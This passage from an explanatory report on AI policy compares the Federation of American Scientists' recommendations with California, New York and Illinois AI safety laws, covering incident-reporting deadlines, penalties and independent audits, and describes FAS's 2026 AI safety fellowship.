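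| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

These measures match parts of FAS's second and third pillars, especially safety plans and incident reports. In the final report, FAS recommends treating the California and New York laws as ways to gather evidence, not as finished models for a federal law. Their different reporting deadlines are a useful experiment. A 72-hour limit warns other companies earlier, while a 15-day limit gives the developer more time to find out what happened. A federal rule could require a short notice first and a full account later.

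Penalties may be too small to matter much on their own. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws may be stronger incentives to comply.

The audits could be more valuable, depending on what auditors check. Under the accord, companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the control standards. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety plan is doing something like verification. The public also needs validation, which means checking whether the plan would prevent serious harm. Auditors whom companies choose and pay may also hesitate to report bad news. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

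All four measures apply mainly to AI developers. They do little about an army that rushes officers through approvals or a hospital that takes weeks to install a patch, although FAS considers such problems a major source of risk. They also don't give CAISI the staff it would need to check developers' reports.

There is no public evidence that the project influenced the accord, the state laws or the new federal guidance. California and New York had passed their laws before FAS published the final report, and FAS cites an earlier government plan and a Senate bill in support of expanding CAISI. Ideas already circulating in Washington and the states better explain the similarities.

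FAS has continued to work on AI policy since the project ended. In October 2026 it announced a new group of AI safety fellows, chosen from 3,700 applicants, in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). They are working on biosecurity, training for AI safety workers, and tests of frontier models for government use. The part-time fellowship runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027 and pays $5,000, according to FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. FAS had already run a round on AI safety in the first half of 2025, so the fellowship did not grow out of the final report. But the fellows develop policy ideas and take them to people who could carry them out, so they could specify some of the budgets, deadlines and responsible agencies that the report leaves out.
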